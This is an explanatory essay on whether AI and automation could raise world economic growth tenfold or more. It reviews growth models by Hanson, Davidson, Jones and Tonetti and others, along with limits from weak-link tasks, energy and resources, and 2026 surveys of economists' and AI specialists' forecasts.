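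In Hanson's model, investors want a return of p + g, where p is the rate at which they discount the future (about 3% a year) and g is growth in consumption per person. Let f be the share of capital that goes into making more capital, divided by the share of the gains that investors keep. (The rest goes to others, for example those who copy a new product.) Capital then grows at f·(p + g), which has to equal g plus population growth n. Solving for g gives

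g = (f·p − n)/(1 − f)

With p at 3% and n at 1.4%, Hanson's figure for 1995, growth hardly changes until f is close to 100%.

| f | Growth in consumption per person |
|---|---|
| 68% | 2% a year |
| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 99% | 157% |

Hanson put f at 13% in 1750 and 68% in 1995, and extended the trend to nearly 100% in about 2150. Little evidence supports this date, because Hanson calculated f from growth rates, so its rise only restates that growth sped up between 1750 and 1995. At today's growth of 3.1%, with the population growing by about 0.9% a year, the same method gives 60%, so by this measure the world has moved away from fast growth since Hanson wrote.

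Full automation could raise growth without that trend, because it would raise the return on capital directly. If capital in a machine economy earned 70% a year, people who discount the future by 3% would choose consumption growth of about 67% a year under Hanson's standard assumptions, which means reinvesting nearly everything. People who care half as much about getting still richer would choose about 33%, and their economy would double about every two years. In both calculations, impatience takes only three percentage points off the return.

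Hanson adds that investments must, on balance, benefit people who did not make them. If investments mostly harmed others, for example by taking business from existing firms, f would stay below 100% even if people invested everything they had.

### Machines that do research

Davidson argued in a 2021 report that AI could restart the ideas feedback loop, because higher output can fund more computers. He asked whether this could cause explosive growth, which the literature on AI and growth defines as growth in gross world product above 30% a year, about ten times the present rate.

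The answer depends on how quickly research gets harder. In the standard model, technology's yearly percentage growth is proportional to L^λ/A^β, where L is the number of researchers and A is now the level of technology. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0 if new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, doubling the number of researchers multiplies technology by 2^(λ/β). Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for λ/β for the whole economy, so twice as many researchers would eventually make technology 26% better.

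Suppose computers do the research but people are still essential in production. Better technology raises output, and the extra output buys more computers, which improve technology again. If λ/β is one third, each round adds a third as much growth as the round before. The total is 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5, so the loop raises long-run growth by half. The loop can sustain growth on its own only if λ/β is at least 1, and above 1 growth becomes hyperbolic.

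The threshold is lower if machines also do more of the production, because the extra output from each improvement can then be invested in capital that raises output again. Hyperbolic growth requires λ/β to exceed 1 − α, where α is again capital's share of income. This threshold is two thirds if capital earns a third of income and zero if machines do everything.

Estimates of λ/β, all from studies that Trammell and Korinek cite or calculations they make from them, vary widely between fields.

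| Field | λ/β |
|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 0.33 |
| Whole economy, allowing for weaker recruits | about 0.6 |
| Software | above 1 |
| Semiconductors | about 5 |

The second row accounts for research fields hiring less able people as they expand, whereas a company can run many copies of its best AI model. The figures for software and semiconductors assume that neither field benefited from progress elsewhere, so they are probably too high. They also don't represent the whole economy, since medicine and construction do not improve the way chips do.

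Automated research could speed up progress for a while even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The total computing capacity of these chips has been doubling about every ten months.

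In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025), fitting a century of technical progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 1,000-fold over those ten years, or about 10,000-fold if experiments and equipment hold researchers back. They think AI would provide far more than this once it matches human researchers.

Keeping up the faster pace is harder. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year while productivity has grown by 1.25%. At that ratio, research effort would have to keep growing by about 40% a year for productivity to keep growing ten times as fast. If chip supply and software efficiency stopped growing that quickly, progress would slow down again.

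### A singularity within six years

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent model of this loop. It includes several fields of research and distinguishes a technological loop from an economic one. In the technological loop, progress in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, which then design better software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. With a single field, this condition is much like the threshold for λ/β.

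They also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years, so this result doesn't require automating most of the economy.

The result depends on several assumptions. AI has to take over every part of software research, and recent trends in AI progress have to be a good guide to the returns to research when AI is far more advanced. Tasks that AI can't yet do must not slow the rest for long. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not change the result if automation spreads fast enough. According to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, but someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean.

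Software also cannot improve forever. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that AI training could become at least 100,000 times more efficient, which is about 17 doublings. If a feedback loop achieved all 17 in six years, efficiency would double about every four months, and further progress would then depend on better or more numerous chips.

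Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, has a more basic objection to reading such a singularity literally. Such models usually treat feedback as continuous, but people or machines need time to design a chip or train a model. Ord calls the time one cycle of feedback takes the "generation time", and proves that output can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

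Ord illustrates this with a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs doing computer research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings in four years. But if no new generation of chips can take less than three months, the doublings take 24, 12 and 6 months, then 3 months each. Growth speeds up for almost four years and then becomes exponential, at a much faster rate than at the start.

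Ord considers a path like this quite plausible for AI capability, with a plateau as improvements run out. If the whole economy followed such a path, growth would accelerate rapidly and then settle at a new steady rate, much more like Hanson's sequence of modes than Roodman's curve.

### Which of the two is more reliable?

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would reliably bring much faster growth, but that automating research alone might not. Automating production speeds up growth in nearly all the models they review, unless people save almost nothing or machines reproduce very slowly.

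Research can raise growth less than expected for reasons besides a low λ/β. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so there may be a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up progress. AI may also need information that only people and firms using new products can supply, and the amount of this information grows with the economy rather than with computing power. Competition could also limit research, because nobody could earn back the cost of an invention if every invention became obsolete within weeks.

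Automating production is a more demanding condition than automating software research, because machines would have to do nearly all physical work. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson suggests that machine labour would start a new mode before any runaway improvement in AI itself, because such a runaway would also need machines as capable as people. So far, the order seems to be the reverse. AI does much of the programming at the companies that build it, while MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

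If machines that can do all production are possible, automated research should bring them sooner. Even a burst of research that would have died out on its own could then lead to a lasting change, and Trammell and Korinek think this may well happen in practice.

### Ten times faster or a hundred times?

Explosive growth, at 30% a year, would double output every 2.6 years, whereas Hanson's pattern implies a doubling every one to four and a half months. Even a correct forecast of explosive growth would therefore give little support to Hanson's figures.

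The best estimates of how fast machines could reproduce come from input-output tables, in which government statisticians record what every industry buys from every other. Steelworks need machinery and electricity, machine makers need steel, and power stations need steel and machinery. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the tables in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann later worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. Binder applied this method to American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, assuming that robots and computers replace workers and that technology otherwise stays the same.

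The resulting economy doubles about once a year if it reinvests everything and every 20 months if it reinvests half. Its growth is slowed by the factories and electricity supply that robots need, which take longer to pay for themselves than the robots do. A robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

Binder's technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, tests how much the result depends on its assumptions. If factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency, the economy can grow at a continuous rate of 0.788 a year, doubling in under 11 months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories run at their current pace, the economy doubles in just over two years. Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up, because capital tied up for two years in an unfinished factory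 could have more than doubled elsewhere. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

Energy appears to be the tightest limit on growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* calculates how long each sector needs to produce enough to replace its own capital, including everything its suppliers use. With current technology, energy is the slowest essential sector, and the economy as a whole cannot keep growing faster than that sector can reproduce itself.

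Other estimates are similar. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that automated factories using present technology could copy themselves about once a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple example in which a factory takes two years to build another, and three-quarters of factories are used to build more factories. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, doubling about every two and a half years. These researchers know one another's work and all assume full automation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be.

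The last column compares each doubling time with the 22.7 years that output takes to double at today's growth of 3.1%.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Speed-up over today |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth (30% a year) | 2.6 years | 9 times |
| Factories that build factories (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 2.5 years | 9 times |
| American industry, half of output reinvested (Binder) | 20 months | 14 times |
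| American industry, all output reinvested (Binder) | 1 year | 23 times |
| Smallest earlier step, repeated (Hanson) | 4½ months | 60 times |
| Largest earlier step, repeated (Hanson) | 1 month | 250 times |

With present technology, machine labour would speed up growth about 10 to 25 times, which is well short of even the smaller step in Hanson's pattern. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* projects monthly doubling, partly because factories can now double their capital in a few weeks to a few months. That figure probably applies to factories that buy their steel, power and parts from others. If the suppliers have to double as well, the whole system takes about a year to double.

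Better technology could close the gap. At 1.25% growth a year, productivity would rise 3.5-fold in a century. If machines reproduced 3.5 times as fast as a result, the doubling time would fall from a year to three and a half months, just inside Hanson's range. Monthly doubling would require about two centuries of progress. A hundredfold rise in the growth rate therefore seems to need automated research as well as automated production.

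Binder's figures measure physical output, whereas GWP measures value. If machines made goods nearly free, factories would account for a shrinking share of that value, as computers did when their price fell. GWP could then grow much more slowly than the number of machines. Binder doesn't convert the figures to GWP, arguing that the prices needed to do so would change radically.

Growth would also take time to build up. In Binder's model of the transition, overall production takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years on average, and that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears in robot joints, limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, around 30 times current output. If production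 kept doubling every three years, going from about 17,000 humanoids a year to a billion would take almost 50 years.

Davidson and Hadshar expect a faster start because they think AI will direct human workers well enough to raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots take over the work. Binder's model can't produce such a jump because it keeps technology fixed.

### Flies, duckweed and bacteria

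Living things show that much faster reproduction is physically possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs, can double their total mass in less than a week. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in under two days, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* in under ten minutes. A machine economy that doubled as quickly as fruit flies can would grow more than 1,000 times as fast as today's economy.

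The comparison is least convincing for flies and bacteria, because they feed on rich material that other organisms have already made. A fly that had to mine and refine its own food would breed much more slowly. Duckweed is a better comparison because it grows from sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals. But it is made mostly of elements found almost everywhere, whereas a robot needs copper, purified silicon and hundreds of specialised parts.

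Machines would probably have to work on a similar scale to match these speeds. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that nanotechnology, in the form of tiny machines that assemble things from individual molecules, might eventually reproduce in days or weeks. Cells already do something like this, so the idea doesn't violate any physical law. But nobody knows how to build an industrial version, and organisms have had several billion years to evolve.

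### A lasting rate or a short burst

Each earlier mode lasted seven to ten doublings, so a new one should hold a roughly steady growth rate for about that many. A tenfold rise in output is only a little over three doublings, so if growth then returned to its old rate, the economy would be much larger but still in the industrial mode.

| What happens | Path of growth | New mode? |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers better, and output rises tenfold | A few fast years, then the old rate | No, a burst |
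| AI does all research, λ/β is below 1 and people remain essential in production | Fast while computing power grows quickly, then close to the old rate | No, a burst |
| AI does all research and λ/β is above 1 | Accelerates until the loop can't get any shorter | Only if a steady faster rate follows |
| Machines do all work and reproduce at a fixed rate | A steady rate 10 to 25 times today's | Yes, if resources last |
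| Machines do all work, and natural resources earn 5% of income | A steady rate about 13 times today's | Yes, though a smaller step than the earlier ones |

Whether fast growth could last long enough to start a new mode depends on physical resources. Binder doubts that minerals would stop growth, because mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would have little effect. Oil is scarcer, and cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would lengthen the economy's doubling time from one year to nearly two.

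Sunlight is the largest source of energy. People use energy at about one ten-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. They calculate that 2% of the ocean surface receives enough sunlight for a 100-fold increase in energy use. Solar panels would need several times that area because they convert only part of the light. At today's copper use per panel, they would also need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times all known and suspected deposits. Builders would have to mine poorer rock or use other metals.

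If energy use rises in proportion to output, these limits allow a fixed number of doublings, and a faster-growing economy completes them sooner. The last column assumes solar farms in space that capture a thousandth of the Sun's energy and raise energy use about a billionfold.

| Doubling time | 100 times today's energy (7 doublings) | All sunlight reaching Earth (13 doublings) | Solar farms in space (30 doublings) |
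|---|---|---|---|
| 22.7 years (today) | 150 years | 300 years | 680 years |
| 2.5 years | 17 years | 33 years | 75 years |
| 1 year | 7 years | 13 years | 30 years |
| 1 month | 7 months | 13 months | 2½ years |

The Earth has enough energy for a new mode to last about as many doublings as the earlier ones, though it would be very short in years. After about 13 months, an economy that doubled every month would be using as much energy as all the sunlight reaching the Earth, which fits Hanson's guess that the next mode would last only a year or so. More efficient use of energy would allow some further doublings, but heat might limit their number, especially with nuclear power, which adds heat that the Earth would not otherwise receive. A hundred times today's energy use comes to about 4 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, similar to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide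 in the air.

Growth could not stay exponential once it depended on resources beyond the Sun. Even if machines spread at the speed of light, the volume of space they could reach would grow only with the cube of time, so the growth rate would fall year after year however quickly they could copy themselves.

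## What could keep growth from reaching a new mode?

Better machines can speed up the whole economy only if they take over nearly everything that production requires. Weak links are tasks that other tasks can't substitute for, so they limit total output however productive the other tasks become. A weak link that machines can eventually take over only delays a transition, but one that always needs a person, or something scarce such as land, could prevent it.

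### How one slow task limits the rest

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combine all the tasks in an economy with this formula:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The equation has the same CES form that Hanson used to combine growth modes, but with a negative power. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour nearly always find an elasticity below one, and σ should be lower still, because their estimates also include the effect of tasks switching from people to machines.

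The formula is easiest to follow when σ is one half. For two tasks it then becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). Suppose a carpenter needs an hour to cut the parts for a table and another hour to assemble it, and so makes half a table an hour. If a machine cuts the parts instantly, output doubles to one table an hour. It can't go higher, because assembly still takes an hour.

More generally, suppose the output of some tasks becomes unlimited and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, total output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

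| What becomes unlimited | Share of GDP | Factor at σ = 0.3 | Factor at σ = 0.5 | Factor at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive labour | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All but a twentieth of the economy | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The first row is an example from a talk Jones gave in May 2026. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer. At the paper's value of 0.3, the gain is under 1%. At an elasticity of one or more, infinite software would make output infinite, which is a good reason to think the true elasticity is below one.

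Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites the 19% gain from replacing all cognitive labour as a reason to expect modest effects for some time. But that calculation leaves out what the replaced workers do next. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%, which is still less than one doubling.

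### How much past growth came from automation?

In the model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm switches a task to machines at the point where the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is then

TFP growth = b + k·m

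where b is improvement that does not depend on machines, k is capital's share of income, and m is how much faster machines improve than people.

To estimate b and m, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade. No agency collects such figures, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks for each sector and rate how far firms had automated each one over time. For American private business, the estimated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. This gives a b of about −0.1% a year and an m of 3.6%. With capital's share at 35%, the two combine to give roughly the actual TFP growth of 1.2% a year.

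Jones and Tonetti then calculated that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Improving machines that do a fixed set of tasks soon adds little, just as faster cutting stops helping a carpenter whose other work still takes as long as before.

The 87% comes from version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026, which carries a warning that its numbers may change. They had already changed since February, when *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a Princeton seminar, put automation's contribution at around half. Jones and Tonetti released a newer version through the National Bureau of Economic Research on 23 November 2026.

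The estimate is also sensitive to its inputs. At an elasticity of 0.1, the lost growth falls to 57%. If the automation rate is only half of what ChatGPT reported, machines' estimated lead over people shrinks from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year, and most of the result disappears. Growth plausibly came mostly from giving machines new tasks, but the exact share depends on a language model's ratings, whose margin of error has not yet been estimated.

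### Two simulated futures

To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti let machines take over research tasks as well. Automation then produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. They simulate one economy in which AI continues past patterns and another in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, at 9.5% a year.

| Version 0.4 | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy automates like the computer industry |
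|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person around 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

These figures have also changed. In the past-patterns chart that Jones showed in February, growth rose through 2.4%, 3.1% and 4.3%. The marked points on the May chart were 2.3%, 2.6% and 3.0%. Projected growth in the fast future has increased, and Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, cites a later version in which it reaches 13% by 2040.

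The fast simulation starts in 2020 with about twice the growth that Americans actually had, so it is better read as a thought experiment than a forecast. Even in this simulation, weak links slow growth. Income becomes infinite about 40 years after the start in the full model, compared with about 23 years under the simple formula for hyperbolic growth.

In the slow future, the path of growth over the next 50 years is more informative than the long-run rate. If the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, long-run growth is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth and Φ measures the strength of the feedback between automation and ideas. Jones and Tonetti put Φ at 0.95 and n at 1% a year, which gives long-run growth of 19% a year. With Φ at 0.90, growth would be 9%, and with Φ above 1 it would explode. With Φ at 0.95 and a constant population, growth would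 fall to zero. Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to tell which of these outcomes to expect.

### How many tasks could stay human?

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring an old building. If machines can never do some of these tasks, growth in their model eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, about 0.5% a year.

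Income could still rise a long way first, because workers whose tasks are taken over by machines can concentrate on the tasks that remain. At an elasticity of 0.3, and with capital's share of income steady, income per person doubles each time the set of tasks people do shrinks by about 38%. The table applies the paper's formulas to an economy that starts with people doing 19% of tasks, as in 2023, and ends with unlimited machine output on everything machines can do. The last two columns show how long machines would need to take over the other tasks, either at the past rate of 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year or at 18%.

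| Tasks that always need people | Rise in income per person | Doublings | Years at 1.7% | Years at 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8-fold | 3 | 79 | 7 |
| 3% | 18-fold | 4 | 109 | 10 |
| 1% | 85-fold | 6 | 173 | 16 |
| 0.5% | 230-fold | 8 | 214 | 20 |

A new mode could last seven to ten doublings, as the earlier ones did, only if people were essential to well under 1% of tasks. If they remained essential to 3%, there would be a very large burst of growth that then faded. This calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that every displaced worker could do the remaining human jobs as well as anyone else.

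The last column uses 18% because growth of 30% a year would require roughly that rate of automation in this model, which is more than ten times the past rate. For output to double as fast as Hanson's pattern implies, the set of tasks done by humans would have to shrink by 38% every one to four and a half months.

### Is the assumed pace of automation too slow?

Coey (2026), discussing an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's work, objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that they fit their model to more than 40 years of data, although the most important news about AI comes from the last three to five years. Jones and Tonetti's own ratings give this objection some support, since they show the automation rate in software rising substantially over time.

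Coey also points out that in the model, new ideas improve all tasks together, whereas firms have strong incentives to aim their research at bottlenecks. But firms always had those incentives, so the past rate of automation already reflects them to some extent. For targeted research to raise that rate, AI would have to make it more effective than before.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input besides people and machines. In the model, a digital worker is a very productive machine, and it removes a weak link only if it can do a task that earlier machines couldn't. Adding digital workers therefore amounts to assuming faster automation.

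McCluskey argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. McCluskey expects robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. McCluskey's main evidence is AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks and early signs that better software can make up for clumsy hardware.

Progress in automating cognitive work is real, and the past-patterns simulation probably underestimates it, but physical work could take longer to automate. Even if a robot could do any job in 2030, manufacturers would have to build very large numbers of them to replace most workers, and robot production has been doubling only about every three years.

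Davidson and colleagues find that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks. This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti, whose fast simulation also produces explosive growth. The two papers differ mainly on how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks, and decades of slow automation can't rule out a faster pace. A long slow period also wouldn't show that weak links are permanent, because the past-patterns simulation gives practically the same growth for the next 75 years whether or not humans keep doing some tasks forever.

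### Obstacles that would delay a transition

Software is the best place to look for weak links today because AI has advanced further there than almost anywhere else. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

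Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it. Under the weak-links formula, a 180% rise in coding output with no change in the other steps would raise releases by 30% if coding made up between a third and a half of the cost of a release. That share is plausible, but 180% is the top of the range, and some of the extra activity may have been code that nobody needed. The finding also covers only one industry at one time. If AI takes over testing and product design too, as it may, releases would catch up with coding.

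Organisations are slow to change even when the technology works. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, which make up much of the work of managers, judges and teachers.

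The slow reorganisation of American factories around electricity supports their argument. It also suggests a limit to the delay, because the large gains came from new plants and didn't require every old factory to adapt. New firms built around AI could likewise replace slower ones. Hospitals, courts and schools face much less of this competition, so they could remain weak links for longer.

The broadest review of such obstacles is *Explosive growth from AI automation* by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023). They assessed nine arguments against explosive growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour across the economy, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. The questions they left open include how strictly governments would regulate AI, whether physical bottlenecks would limit production and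 how quickly automation would proceed.

A law can create a weak link by requiring a person to do something that a machine could do, such as driving a lorry or approving a prescription. Driverless cars finished a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency, but most cars still have human drivers more than 20 years later. Regulation is part of the reason, but the technology also took a long time to become safe enough.

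Restrictions would have to last and cover nearly the whole world to prevent a transition altogether. Suppose a country with 1% of world output allowed full automation and grew 25% a year while everyone else grew 3%. Its output would match the rest of the world's after about 24 years. A country with a quarter of world output would need about six years. A small country could hardly grow this fast without imported chips, minerals and energy, so the main producers of these could delay the transition for longer by withholding them.

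Slow physical experiments limit research in the same way that the hour of assembly limits the carpenter. If a new drug takes ten years to develop and six of those are clinical trials, instant thinking could remove at most the other four years, which would make development about 1.7 times as fast. Machines could run many more trials at once and choose better candidates, but a trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years. Jones adds that people have to decide which hypotheses are worth testing, however fast their computers calculate.

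Slow research would be less of an obstacle to a modest increase in the growth rate than to a hundredfold one. Growing much faster than machine labour would allow with present technology seems to require much better machines, and therefore many experiments to develop them.

### Obstacles that could prevent one

People may go on wanting things that only other people can provide. In a 2026 opinion piece in The Korea Times, *From AI boom to economic bust*, Ian Goldin of Oxford argues that AI will do little for productivity in care, construction, hospitality and personal services. He thinks AI could double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, but these make up only about 20% of the American and British economies, so total output would rise by 20%. If the elasticity of substitution between these sectors and the rest of the economy were 0.3 and no workers changed jobs, the rise would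 be only about 8%.

However, Goldin's list of affected industries is short. The same article cites an estimate by Goldin's own research group that up to half of American and British jobs are vulnerable to automation. Construction depends much more on physical skill than on human company, so capable robots could do most of it. Goldin argues more convincingly that if AI helps people live longer before it can treat dementia, more workers will have to move into care.

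In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue more generally that growth can take off only if people keep spending heavily on what machines make. When machines make something cheap, people usually spend a smaller share of their income on it and more on whatever is still expensive, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. GDP growth is roughly an average of growth across sectors, weighted by spending, so this shift can slow it a lot. If machine-made goods grow 30% a year and human services 0.5%, total growth is about 15% when half of all spending goes to human services, but only 3.5% when nine-tenths does.

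This limit applies to what people consume, and a fast-growing machine economy would consume relatively little of its output. If owners reinvested 80% of output in factories, power stations and robots, human services could be at most 20% of spending. It is uncertain whether people would invest so much. Moll and Imas note that someone has to buy the output, and that firms will keep building only if they expect enough demand. A society that mainly wanted more nurses, teachers and live music would have little use for a thousand times as many factories. Demand for human services could therefore prevent a new mode in measured output, though probably only if people chose to consume most of their income.

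Moll and Imas list three more conditions for double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years, and say that all five must hold: fast automation across the whole economy, no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy economic value, and explosive technological progress from AI automating research. Some of these conditions tend to occur together, so listing them separately can make such growth look less likely than it is. For example, AI that could do nearly every job could also do most research. The research condition may not be necessary, since in most models automating production speeds up growth even when technical progress is slow.

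Scarce land, minerals and energy are weak links of another kind, because more work can't create more land. The previous section's model in which growth rose about 13-fold keeps natural resources at 5% of income forever, which requires an elasticity of substitution of one between resources and other inputs. With an elasticity of one half, unlimited amounts of every other input could raise output only 20-fold, or just over four doublings. With an elasticity of 0.3, the limit is 3.6-fold.

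These ceilings hold only if technology never becomes more resource-efficient. Coal greatly reduced English industry's need for land, and machines could similarly reduce the need for scarce resources by using solar power and more abundant metals. Energy is physically plentiful enough for a new mode, but it is less clear whether new substitutes could keep up with an economy that doubles every year or two. Goldin expects that in the shorter run, data centres will push up electricity prices and interest rates, which would slow investment.

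The last threat is that AI could make it easier to damage the economy. Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, because breaking one link can do great damage. In the formula, at an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited software adds less than 1% to output, but losing half of all software cuts output by about 3%, and losing nine-tenths cuts it by about half. An economy could recover from one such attack as it does from a war or a recession. But if AI made attacks easier faster than it improved defences, repeated damage could keep growth from ever settling at a higher rate.

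## What do current forecasts and economic data show?

The typical forecaster expects American growth to stay between about 2% and 5% a year until 2050, even if AI advances quickly. Economic data for 2026 show a boom in building data centres but little sign that the economy as a whole has started to grow faster. Most of these forecasts and figures cover only the United States, which produces about a quarter of GWP.

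### What economists and AI specialists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of American growth from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. About half of the AI specialists worked at AI companies and the rest in policy research. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

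Respondents gave an overall forecast and one for each of three scenarios about what AI can do by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. With moderate progress, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

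The table shows median forecasts of yearly GDP growth for 2045–2049. The last column gives the range of the middle half of answers for rapid progress.

| Group | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Middle half, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 3.0–4.5% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.1–10% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.6–5.0% |
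| Public | 3.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.1–7.0% |

No group's median forecast is close to explosive growth of 30% a year, but the AI specialists disagree widely. A quarter of them expect growth of at least 10% if progress is rapid, and a quarter see at least a one-in-ten chance of growth above about 16%. The typical economist's 80% range is also wide, from 1% to 7%.

Karger and colleagues attribute about 80% of the variation in the economists' forecasts to each economist's own uncertainty, 19% to disagreement about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI, and only 0.3% to disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is. Some of the 19% may still be disagreement about AI, because two people reading the same scenario can imagine quite different AI systems.

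The economists most often expected modest growth because adoption is slow, and gave electricity and personal computers as examples. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. These are good reasons to expect modest growth up to 2030, but they are less convincing for the late 2040s. If AI surpassed people at most tasks in 2030, growth of only 3.5% some 15 to 20 years later would mean that the remaining weak links had held the economy back the whole time. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on past growth, which the survey displayed prominently. However, the models that produce explosive growth usually need machines to do nearly all tasks, which is a stronger condition than surpassing people at most of them.

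Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, and just two of the 69 economists came from its group of especially well-known economists. Open Philanthropy funded the survey and also published Roodman's essay on explosive growth, so the funder's interests are unlikely to explain the modest forecasts. A separate panel answered similar questions in February 2026 and thought rapid progress more likely, but its growth forecasts were only slightly higher.

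### Sceptical estimates and a company's scenarios

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, raising productivity by less than 1% over a decade. Karger and colleagues attribute the low estimate to his judgement that most tasks exposed to AI are of low value or too hard to automate reliably. The estimate is therefore of little use for predicting the effects of much more capable AI. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. The OECD has a higher estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year for labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to AI.

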